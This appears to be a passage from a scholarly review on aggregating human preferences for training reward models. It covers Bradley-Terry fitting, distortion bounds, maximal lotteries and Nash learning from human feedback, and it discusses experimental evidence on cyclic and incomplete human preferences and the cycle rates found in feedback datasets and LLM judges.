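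Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as they are and allow each answer a small correction to its linear score. For example, if a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can put b first. If their scores equal these values, adding 1.001 to b's score ranks them b, c, a. A linear program finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the paper's method for breaking cycles allows.

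The total correction measures how far people's preferences are from anything the linear formula can express. For a fixed minimum gap between scores, the total can grow with the square of the number of answers. The corrections apply only to answers in the data, so a new answer receives only its linear score. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed another method that penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset about deliberation, this method violated 16 per cent fewer of the unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

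### What comparisons do not reveal

Rankings leave out how much people care, just as they left out how much cheaper or larger one of Dana's flats was than another. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more. Under this assumption, if one person makes the same comparisons many times, we can work out the gaps between her scores from how often she chooses each option. But this method fails when we combine choices from different people.

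Suppose everyone in one population values A 0.4 points more than B. In another population, three quarters of people value A 1.38 points more, and one quarter value B 6 points more. By the Bradley-Terry formula, both populations choose A 60 per cent of the time. Yet on average, A is better by 0.4 points in the first population, and B is better by about 0.46 points in the second. More comparisons of this kind would not show which option is better on average, because both populations produce the same data.

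Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem arises whenever the chance of choosing an answer is not a linear function of the difference in value. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens for large differences, so someone with a very strong preference affects the totals only slightly more than someone with a fairly strong one.

Asking each annotator more questions can help distinguish disagreement from indifference. With one comparison each, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between two opposed camps. With two comparisons each, the camps show up as correlations between people's choices. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

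Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much welfare can be lost because of this missing information. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that someone whose utilities for two answers differ by d chooses the better one with probability σ(kd). People choose more reliably when k is larger. If k is 5, someone whose utilities differ by 1, the maximum, chooses the better answer 99 per cent of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

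No method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2 if each person makes only one comparison. When k is 5, people could get about two and a half times as much utility on average from the best answer as from the one the method chooses. A reward model does worse, because if there is no limit on how far training can move the language model, its distortion is at least about k when k is large, and at most of the order of k².

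In practice, engineers limit how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues prove that under this limit, a reward model's distortion can grow exponentially with k. If the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently, no function of k bounds the distortion. Only the order of the scores matters when training has no limit, but under a limit the size of each gap between scores also affects how the model trades one answer against another, and these gaps do not measure differences in people's average utilities.

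The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably. When k is small, the chance of choosing an answer rises almost in proportion to the difference in utility, so vote shares track average utility closely. When k is large, people nearly always choose the answer they prefer, even if only slightly, so their choices reveal little more than a ranking.

These bounds describe the worst possible population, and a real population may lose much less. They also assume unlimited comparison data and consider one prompt at a time. Averaging everyone's utilities also requires a common scale, so the result depends on how we compare different people's utilities, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

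### Cycles and what the model can distinguish

If majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, no reward model can match all of them. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) concludes that cycles are almost inevitable. As Xiao and colleagues describe the result, the chance of a cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows, even with three annotators.

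The result is about people with random preferences. The case where every ranking is equally probable shows why cycles become so likely. Three annotators who rank three answers then produce a cycle one time in 18. We can divide 300 answers into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3 per cent.

But real annotators, like voters, don't rank answers at random, so cycles may be much rarer in practice. A cycle among 300 answers may also be harmless. If one answer beats all the others, a cycle among the worst ones doesn't affect which answer is best. So we can't infer from the theorem how often cycles affect the answers a chatbot might give.

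A reward model's error also depends on which answers it can tell apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from features that treat different answers as the same, and the other from preferences that no single score could match, even with perfect features.

In one example, two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the model's features have the same value for A and C, it must give those two answers the same score. This effectively merges them into one answer, against which B wins half its comparisons, so there is no cycle. If the features distinguish all three answers, the cycle remains, and the model can do no better than give all three equal scores.

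Dong and colleagues argue that richer features therefore involve a trade-off, because they reduce the first kind of error but can increase the second. In their example, though, the best fit gives all the answers equal scores with either set of features, so the total error is the same. More generally, adding features cannot make the best possible fit worse if the score can be any function of the features, because that function need not depend on the added ones.

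An intermediate number of features often worked best in the paper's tests on synthetic data and three real datasets. This is more likely due to limited data or the fitting method than to the cycles alone. The analysis is still useful for interpreting the data, since a reward model that shows no sign of a cycle may be unable to distinguish between the answers.

### Choosing without a score

We can avoid scoring a cycle by choosing answers at random, using a set of probabilities called a maximal lottery. To compare two lotteries, we draw an answer from each and see which one a random annotator prefers. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against every other lottery. For any finite list of answers, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and we can find one by linear programming.

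*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three groups of people. Each group has one firm preference and otherwise chooses at random. The first group always prefers B to A, the second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. Overall, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B.

| Group sizes | Highest fitted score | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
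| 30%, 35%, 35% | A | A 35%, B 35%, C 30% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | B | A 30%, B 30%, C 40% |

With a reward model and no penalty for departing from its original behaviour, the chatbot always gives A in the first case and B in the second. A small change in the groups can completely change its behaviour, whereas the lottery's probabilities change only gradually. No reward for individual answers could make this lottery the only best policy, because a lottery's expected reward is an average of its answers' rewards and cannot exceed the highest of them.

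A maximal lottery divides the probability between answers only when no answer beats all the others. In the first example, a beats both b and c, so the lottery always chooses a. This protects the majority, but 40 per cent of people always get the answer they like least.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Engineers train a model that compares two answers and predicts which one people would prefer. This model can represent cycles because it doesn't score each answer separately. Munos and colleagues point out that it also depends much less on which answers the engineers sampled, since it doesn't compare each answer with an average competitor. The engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model predicts people would prefer to an opponent's. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the chatbot's current and original behaviour. The goal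 is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve its chance of winning by changing its behaviour. For a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has a distortion of about k/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee with one comparison per person. The guarantee holds even when engineers limit how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour, and regardless of how they sample the comparisons. When k is 5, people get at least about 40 per cent of the best achievable average utility. A reward model may still do better for a particular population, since the guarantee is about worst cases.

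Randomising also means that two people who ask the same question can get different answers. This is fine if they want a poem, but hard to justify if they ask whether to see a doctor. When there is a cycle, a majority would prefer some other answer to whichever one the lottery draws. Someone who shares Diamond's view of the coin toss may still think the lottery fairer than always giving one group's favourite. Near-duplicates can also remain a problem. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but adding an almost identical one can.

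Nash learning also measures how often an answer wins, but not by how much. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, and an excellent answer scores 5, an ordinary one 0 and a terrible one −10. A chatbot that gives excellent answers 60 per cent of the time and terrible ones 40 per cent of the time wins about 60 per cent of comparisons with a chatbot that always gives ordinary answers. If the engineers can build only these two, Nash learning favours the first, even though its average score is −1 and the second's is 0.

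## Experiments on human choice

The proofs about reward models mostly assumed that each annotator can rank the answers, so problems arose only when engineers combined the rankings. But even one person's choices may fit no utility function. Her preferences may run in a cycle, she may refuse to give up any of one good for any amount of another, or she may be unable to compare some options. Psychologists and economists have looked for all three. The main difficulty is that a mistake can look just like an unusual preference.

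### Choosing in a circle

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, claimed that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's actual preferences, even approximately. Part of his evidence came from 62 college students, who compared three hypothetical marriage partners two at a time. Fishburn gives the descriptions of the partners.

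| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

X is better than Y on intelligence and wealth, Y is better than Z on intelligence and looks, and Z is better than X on looks and wealth. A student who always chose the partner who was better on two of the three criteria would choose in a circle, as Dana would if she counted criteria. Seventeen of the 62 students chose in this circle, and none chose in the opposite one.

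But each student answered each question only once. Of the students, 39 preferred X to Y, 57 preferred Y to Z and 33 preferred Z to X. If every student had answered at random with those odds, about 19 would have shown all three of these preferences, which form a cycle, and about one would have shown the reverse cycle. So the cycles may come from students who could hardly decide between X and Z and picked one arbitrarily. To find out whether someone has cyclic preferences, an experimenter has to ask her the same questions many times.

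Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for cycles in people's choices and had a theory about which ones to expect. He thought people sometimes follow a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. They first compare two options on the most important attribute, and if the difference is larger than some threshold, they choose the option that is better on that attribute. Otherwise they ignore the difference and go on to the next attribute.

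His example is an employer who cares much more about intelligence than experience, but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. When she compares two applicants, she chooses the one with the higher score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose she has three applicants.

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
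| Z | 126 | 2 |

X and Y are only 3 points apart, so she prefers X, who has more experience. For the same reason she prefers Y to Z. But Z scores 6 points higher than X, so she prefers Z to X. Strict lexicographic preferences never produce a cycle like this. The cycle arises because she ignores two small differences that add up to a large one. She could allow for unreliable scores and still avoid the cycle by giving each IQ point less weight.

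Tversky built five gambles on the same pattern.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the odds of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. He expected some people to choose between neighbours by the prize, and between a and e by the odds.

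Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose answers roughly fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, all in the direction he predicted, and he judged the result statistically significant for five of them. The first student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but she also chose e over a 85 per cent of the time.

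One student explained afterwards that neighbouring gambles differed only slightly, so he took the higher payoff, but a and e differed enough that he took the better odds. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

The number of students who met the criterion of the preliminary test depended on the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 new students, 13 met it with the original gambles, 6 when the steps in probability were twice as large, and 8 when the steps in the prize were smaller. Tversky wanted to find out whether he could produce reliable cycles, and he said he was not testing whether human preferences are transitive in general.

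In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of the students and gave each a set of applicants spaced to match the threshold that the student's earlier choices suggested. Cycles appeared in 31 per cent of the triples of applicants. The best-fitting transitive preferences predicted 20 per cent, and the semiorder predicted 30 per cent. One student, shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake. But when he heard the semiorder rule, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

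People can also choose in cycles without ignoring anything. Suppose Dana compares two flats one criterion at a time, then adds up the advantages and subtracts the disadvantages. A difference of two points feels less than twice as large to her as a difference of one, so she counts each difference as its square root. Flat A scored (3, 1, 2), B (2, 3, 1) and C (1, 2, 3). A beats B by one point on both price and location, for a total of 2, and loses by two points on size, which counts as about 1.4, so she prefers A. By the same calculation she prefers B to C, and C to A.

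Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this way of comparing options is sure to avoid cycles only if every difference counts in exact proportion to its size. It then gives the same answers as adding up a score for each option. He also thought comparing options attribute by attribute was often easier and more natural than scoring each one as a whole, because people compare like with like.

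### One person with several rankings

In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that Tversky's standard can find cycles where there are none. They describe a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day, so she ranks the places A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on the third. Over the term she therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her three rankings are the same as those of Ann, Ben and Cara, and counting her choices produces the same Condorcet cycle, even though she has an ordinary ranking on any given day.

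Their own standard lets a person's ranking vary in any way, as long as it is transitive each time she chooses. A transitive ranking can include at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the percentages of the time she makes these three choices can add up to at most 200. The professor's percentages add up to exactly 200. A colleague who chose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and C over A 30 per cent would fail this standard, because his percentages add up to 210, but he would meet Tversky's.

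Tversky's first student chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent and e over a 85 per cent, a total of 215 per cent. With only 20 answers for each pair, chance could easily explain the excess. Six of the eight students went over the limit for at least one triple, but Regenwetter and colleagues found that the excess was statistically significant for only one of them. Iverson and Falmagne had reported in 1985 that the usual test is invalid when the hypothesis consists of inequalities, so that only one student's cycles were significant even by Tversky's own standard. Regenwetter and colleagues found fewer than 25 citations of this correction over 20 years, compared with more than 600 of Tversky's paper.

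They also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. The students chose among Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, cash gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals, and saw each pair 20 times. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices violated the limit significantly, both from the same student. Of 107 further data sets, including May's, that pooled the answers of many people, four violated the limit significantly, about as many as the five or so expected by chance from a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

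These results are good evidence against Tversky's reading of his data, but weaker evidence that people have no cyclic preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but presses the wrong button one time in three. She then makes each of these three choices two times in three, so her shares total 200 per cent, the most the test allows, and she passes. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would detect 77 per cent of the alternatives to their model, but they drew those alternatives at random from all possible patterns of choice. We can't infer from that figure how often the test would detect a noisy version of the cycle that Tversky predicted.

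The psychologist Michael Birnbaum raised a related objection. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of the days, and has the reverse preferences on the other half. She chooses each option half the time in every pair, so her shares total only 150 per cent, even though her preferences are cyclic every day. Shares calculated over many days don't show which answers she gave together. The method also assumes that her answers are independent of one another, and Birnbaum argued that they often are not.

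Birnbaum preferred to ask each question at least twice in a session and look for people who gave the same pattern of answers both times. Suppose people err on one answer in ten. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C will show the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A only if she errs on A against C and gets the other two right. This happens 8 per cent of the time, so the chance that she shows the cycle both times is less than 1 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for someone whose real preferences follow that cycle. Birnbaum and his colleagues ran several studies of this kind, including one with gambles like Tversky's, and very few people repeated a cycle.

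Two methods with different weaknesses therefore both indicate that stable cycles are rare, at least for simple gambles. This supports the use of utility functions, but only partly. If Regenwetter and colleagues are right, a person's utility function may differ between Monday and Friday. Fitting a single score to her choices over a month would combine those different rankings, as a reward model combines the rankings of different annotators.

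### How close people come to a utility function

A more general test of consistency than looking for cycles among three options is to let people divide a budget at many different prices and check whether any utility function fits all of their choices. The economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem in 1967 showing that a sensible one exists unless the choices contradict each other. They do, for example, if someone buys one bundle when a second is cheaper, and later buys the second when the first is cheaper.

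In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 154 people who had repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three states of the world. The second state had a known chance of one third, and the chances of the other two were unknown. Only 20 people, or 13 per cent, made choices that fitted a utility function perfectly.

That figure overstates people's inconsistency, because one slip in a long series of choices is enough to fail. Dembo and colleagues also measured how much each person's budgets would have to shrink to remove all the contradictions. A score of 0.95 means that inconsistent choices wasted at most 5 per cent of the person's money. About 68 per cent of people scored above 0.9 even when the utility function also had to treat the two uncertain states alike and respect the odds that people knew. Only 29 per cent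 did when it had to be an expected utility with equal chances for all three states.

Much of the difference comes from people who avoid unknown odds. Suppose someone buys more of the second asset than of either of the others, even though one of them is cheaper, and does so again when the prices of those two are swapped. The first purchase makes sense only if she thinks the first state has a chance below one third, and the second purchase only if she thinks the third state does. These cannot both be true, because the two chances add up to two thirds. So no expected utility function with a single set of probabilities fits her choices, but some other utility function does.

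So most of these people came close to having a utility function, but many did not come close to having an expected utility function. Dembo and colleagues found about as much consistency in an earlier experiment where people knew all the odds.

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary consumer goods. His 138 subjects saw 50 menus and could choose more than one item from each. Most came close to maximising a utility function, but typically one that gave equal utility to the goods in each of more than three pairs. If they had been forced to pick a single item, some of those ties would have looked like changes of mind.

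### Refusing to trade

When economists estimate the value of nature by asking people what they would pay to protect it, some people reply that no amount of money would make up for the loss of a forest or a species. In 1995 Clive Spash and Nick Hanley reported a survey in which a significant share of respondents refused to trade biodiversity for other goods. Spash and Hanley described these preferences as lexicographic, and concluded that the sums people name in such surveys fail as a measure of welfare.

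Someone may also refuse to name a price because she thinks polluters should pay, or because she dislikes the question. Spash and Hanley also found that respondents understood very little about biodiversity. A limited priority is also more plausible than a strict one. For example, a respondent might put biodiversity first only after she has enough to live on.

In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called values that people refuse to trade, especially for money, "protected values". In five experiments, people who resisted trading a value also tended to treat the amount at stake as unimportant. They might say, for instance, that destroying a small part of a forest is as bad as destroying a large part. They also tended to feel angry at the thought of a trade and to deny that any trade was necessary.

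That indifference to quantity is evidence against the refusals being lexicographic preferences. The buyer who puts safety first cares about every millionth of a point of safety. Someone with a protected value seems instead to follow a rule against taking part in a certain kind of act, as Baron and Spranca proposed. When no risk is involved, a utility function can represent such a rule, because an act either breaks it or doesn't. The buyer's cutoff for safe enough cars was represented in the same way, with a bonus of 11 points for cars that met it.

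Many refusals are also not absolute. In experiments that Baron and Sarah Leshner published in 2000, people who had called a value untradeable often accepted a trade when the harm was small or unlikely enough. Some also gave up the absolute rule after the experimenters asked them to think of counterexamples. We would expect this from people who give the value a very large but finite weight and haven't thought about extreme cases, but it is also possible that the experimenters talked them out of a sincere commitment.

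Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people judge others who consider such trades. In one story, a hospital administrator can pay for a transplant to save a five-year-old boy or spend the money on other hospital needs. In another version, he can save only one of two children. People thought better of him for deliberating at length when he was choosing between two children, but worse of him when he was choosing between the boy and money, even if he finally saved the boy. Tetlock called a choice between a sacred value and money a taboo trade-off.

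Anyone who expects this reaction has a reason to refuse quickly and publicly, whatever her preferences. The reaction also explains why the wording matters. If someone points out that the hospital would save other patients by spending the money elsewhere, the same decision becomes a choice between lives, and considering it is no longer shameful.

The form of the question can also change the apparent exchange rate. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* discusses a systematic difference between choosing and matching. In a choice, people see two options described on two criteria and pick one. In matching, they see the same kind of options with one number missing, and fill in the number that would make the two equally good. In a well-known 1988 study, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a much higher cost. Most people who chose between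 the programmes picked the one that saved more lives. But when others filled in a missing number, their answers nearly always implied that the extra lives were not worth the extra cost.

If the people in the two groups had definite exchange rates between lives and money, the two methods should have given roughly the same answer. When people choose, they seem to favour the criterion they think most important, so they look more lexicographic than when they have to name an amount. Neither method obviously reveals what they want. Perhaps many people have no precise exchange rate and work one out when somebody asks.

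### Declining to choose

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered how often people cannot compare two options to be a question of fact. The question is hard to answer by experiment because experimenters usually make people choose, and someone with no preference will still pick something.

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost. Someone who preferred one lottery could take it, and someone who found them equally good could take either and save the money. Paying to wait therefore suggests that a person could not compare the lotteries. They concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, discuss the main objection, which is that people may pay because they like to keep their options open. A person with complete preferences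 might do this if she expected her tastes to change.

Another approach is to let people leave the decision to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, did this with choices between prospects with known odds and prospects with unknown odds. About half of the participants chose in a way that conflicts with complete preferences combined with a weak form of the independence axiom. The result alone doesn't establish which of the two assumptions failed, because a person may have a good reason to want a coin toss. Suppose an urn contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either colour might have very poor odds, but someone who tosses a coin to choose the colour has a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

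Their second experiment distinguished between these explanations. Of the participants who had shown the pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. Incomplete preferences were therefore the better explanation for about a quarter of all participants. Further experiments ruled out several other causes, including mistakes and regret.

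In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) developed a method to identify all the choices that broad classes of complete preferences would allow. Any choice outside this set shows that the person cannot rank the options. They found that flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain the choices of people who departed from expected utility. Some people randomised because they were indifferent, some to hedge against unknown odds, and some because they could not compare the options.

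Asking people directly is simpler, if they have a reason to answer honestly. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked more than 1,300 people online to rank pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. A gamble might pay $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could say that they preferred one gamble, that they were indifferent, or that they did not know. Nielsen and Rigotti used the rankings to estimate each participant's preferences, and paid them according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never saw. Skipping a question therefore did no harm, but a guess could make the estimate less accurate.

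In the main sample, 39 per cent of people declined to rank at least one pair of gambles. Refusals made up only about 3 per cent of all comparisons, and only about 7 per cent among people who declined at least once. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who declined at least once rose to 76 per cent.

People took longest over the questions they declined, which suggests that they were not skipping them to save effort. Their indecision also had little to do with uncertainty about how likely a verb was. Among people who were unsure of this, 43 per cent declined at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. When other participants learned the exact probability of the event, about the same proportion declined. The indecision therefore seems to come mostly from unsettled tastes, which a set of utility functions describes better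 than a set of probabilities does.

The same people also compared the gambles with no option to decline or call them equal. Cycles became far more common, and pairs that people had declined or called equal could explain about a third of them. May and Tversky also made every student choose, so some of their cycles may have come from such pairs too.

Ninety-five per cent of people reversed a strict preference at least once between the two versions of the task. Nielsen and Rigotti count these reversals as a further kind of evidence, though I would give them less weight if they stood alone.

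Someone who makes a mistake on one answer in twenty has a 79 per cent chance of making at least one in thirty comparisons, so reversals this widespread may be mostly errors. But the reversals occurred most often on the questions that other people declined, which suggests that some comparisons are hard for nearly everyone.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) supports the view that hesitation differs from inconsistency. Most participants who put off choices departed from utility maximisation because they sometimes hesitated, not because the choices they did make conflicted. Transitive but incomplete preferences explained the behaviour of most of these participants better than a single utility function did.

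The measured shares range from 3 per cent of comparisons to 76 per cent of participants, partly because they measure different things. Weighing years of life against their quality, as a patient may have to, is also much harder than choosing between simple gambles for small sums such as $2 and $14, and the rise to 76 per cent suggests that this difficulty matters a great deal.

### Preferences and mistakes

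Suppose a student chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time. She may have cyclic preferences and make many errors, have a ranking that changes from day to day, or have no preference and choose on a whim. All three can produce the same percentages, so more answers of the same kind won't show which explanation is correct.

Consistent choices can also mislead, because they can arise by chance. Someone who chooses between each pair of three options by tossing a coin will produce a transitive ranking three times in four, since only two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. With five options, the chance falls to 12 per cent. An experiment therefore needs several options and repeated questions before consistency is good evidence that someone has a preference.

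Letting people choose again can help show which inconsistencies are mistakes. If a student drops her cycle once she notices it, we have some reason to call it a mistake, though she may only be embarrassed. People can also become more consistent without being told anything. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* reports some evidence that people who had to choose every time learned about their own preferences during the experiment. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) studies this by showing 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback, and letting them avoid a choice at a cost. Early inconsistencies were probably errors if people become more consistent with repetition, but people who keep alternating between the same options may be indifferent.

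Some people might keep cyclic preferences even after thinking them through. Fishburn thinks that reasonable people sometimes have such preferences and that they reflect their true feelings. One of his examples has four equally likely states and four acts. The first act pays $10,000, $9,000, $8,000 and $7,000 in the four states, and the second pays $9,000, $8,000, $7,000 and $10,000. Someone might prefer the first because it pays more in three of the four states, and so will probably turn out better. The third and fourth acts each shift the prizes along by one more place, so each act beats the next in three states and the fourth beats the first. All four acts are identical as lotteries. A person who is told this and still prefers the first act to the second has not misunderstood anything, although a dealer could charge her for trading her way around the cycle.

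Choices alone cannot show whether a person is wrong to want what she wants, but they can show whether a pattern in her choices is stable, whether it survives a change of wording, and how much money it costs her. By those tests, stable cycles and absolute refusals to trade look uncommon, while hesitation and dependence on the form of the question look common. Errors should be averaged out, but a person who gave an answer only because she had to choose may prefer that nobody use it to predict what she wants.

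## Measurements of disagreement and cycles in feedback data

Psychologists look for cycles by repeatedly asking one person to compare several options. Engineers who collect comparisons to train language models rarely do this, so most of their data could not contain a cycle even if every annotator had cyclic preferences.

### Why most datasets cannot show a cycle

A cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, and someone has to compare every pair of them. The usual dataset has only two answers per prompt. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, each with a conversation, one chosen answer and one rejected answer. If only one person labels a pair, the data cannot show disagreement either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also kept many pairs without rechecking them because a Bradley-Terry reward model was already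 confident about them, which favours comparisons that a single score can explain.

Other datasets rule out cycles by deriving preferences from scores. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, almost all from SHP-2, a collection of comments from sites such as Reddit. In SHP-2, one comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later but still has a higher score. Since the preferred comment always has the higher score, these preferences cannot form a cycle. In HelpSteer2, annotators rate each answer separately from 1 to 5, so no single annotator's preferences can form a cycle either.

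### How often annotators disagree

In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators marked each of 12,000 pairs of answers. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators preferred different answers in 24 per cent of the pairs. That figure excludes pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, so the full rate of disagreement is higher.

Disagreement doesn't imply a cycle. If more than half of the annotators share one ranking, the majority's preferences simply follow it.

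Some disagreement comes from people who have no real opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identified annotators who gave highly inconsistent answers in two datasets. Removing them changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Their answers were skewed in one direction, so collecting more of them would not cancel the error. Some of these annotators may have been undecided rather than careless.

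Careful raters can disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement about the safety of mental-health answers to raters' different frameworks and norms. Averaging their ratings would produce a compromise that may match nobody's view.

### Human votes on models

Few studies directly count majority cycles in human feedback, and the available ones compare models rather than answers. They use votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two language models and vote for the better one.

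*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three of the weaker models in 33,000 Arena conversations. The data covered 20 models, or 190 pairs, so each pair averaged about 174 votes. With that many votes, the split between two evenly matched models would be 54% to 46% or more uneven about three times in ten. The cycle may therefore be due to chance.

The votes are clearer at the top of the ranking. In the Arena data that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner among the selected models, but the win rates still violated stricter consistency conditions.

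*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) gives one reason such conditions fail. Among 1.8 million Arena votes, those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The paper proposes that people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so these votes are evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula but not against a single ranking of the models.

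### Cycles in the verdicts of LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a human. It can compare every pair in a large set of answers, so researchers have been able to count the cycles in its comparisons directly.

Jahan and colleagues asked three judges to compare sets of three answers to the same question. They counted a violation when a judge chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, used four answers per prompt and counted any prompt with a cycle of three or more answers, ignoring ties. The last column gives the rate for a judge that picks the winner of each pair by coin toss.

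| Judge | Answers compared | Measured cycle rate | Rate for coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 4.7% | 25% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 3 | 12.2% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 15.3% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 8.2% | 62.5% |

All five judges are far more consistent than random choice. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 have similar cycle rates, but GPT-5.2's is the better result because it compared four answers, which gives more chances for a cycle. Newer models may do better.

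Jahan and colleagues treat a set of three options, A, B and C, as untestable if B beats both A and C, because no cycle is then possible. If their percentages exclude these sets, cycles make up a smaller share of all sets of three than reported.

Low error rates could produce cycle rates like these. Suppose a judge has a fixed ranking of three answers but reverses each comparison independently with probability e. The three comparisons then form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). Error rates of about 5, 14 and 19 per cent would give the first three figures in the table. With four answers, an error rate below 2 per cent would give GPT-5.2's figure.

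Liu and colleagues attribute the cycles mainly to random error, but that conclusion depends on their model of how judges err. Jahan and colleagues asked each judge about every pair three times, at the setting that makes a model's output least random, and took the majority verdict, so random variation between runs is a less likely cause of their judges' cycles. If Gemini's three verdicts were independent, it would have to err in about 28 per cent of single runs for its majority verdict to be wrong 19 per cent of the time, so it is more likely to be repeating the same errors across runs.

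Consistently favoring answers in one position is a repeatable error that can create cycles. If a judge sees the pairs as A and B, B and C, and C and A, and always picks the first answer, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Swapping the order of the answers lowered Gemini's and Llama's accuracy by nearly two percentage points and changed GPT-4o's by only half a point. The judges with more cycles were therefore also more sensitive to position, but three judges are too few to establish the connection.

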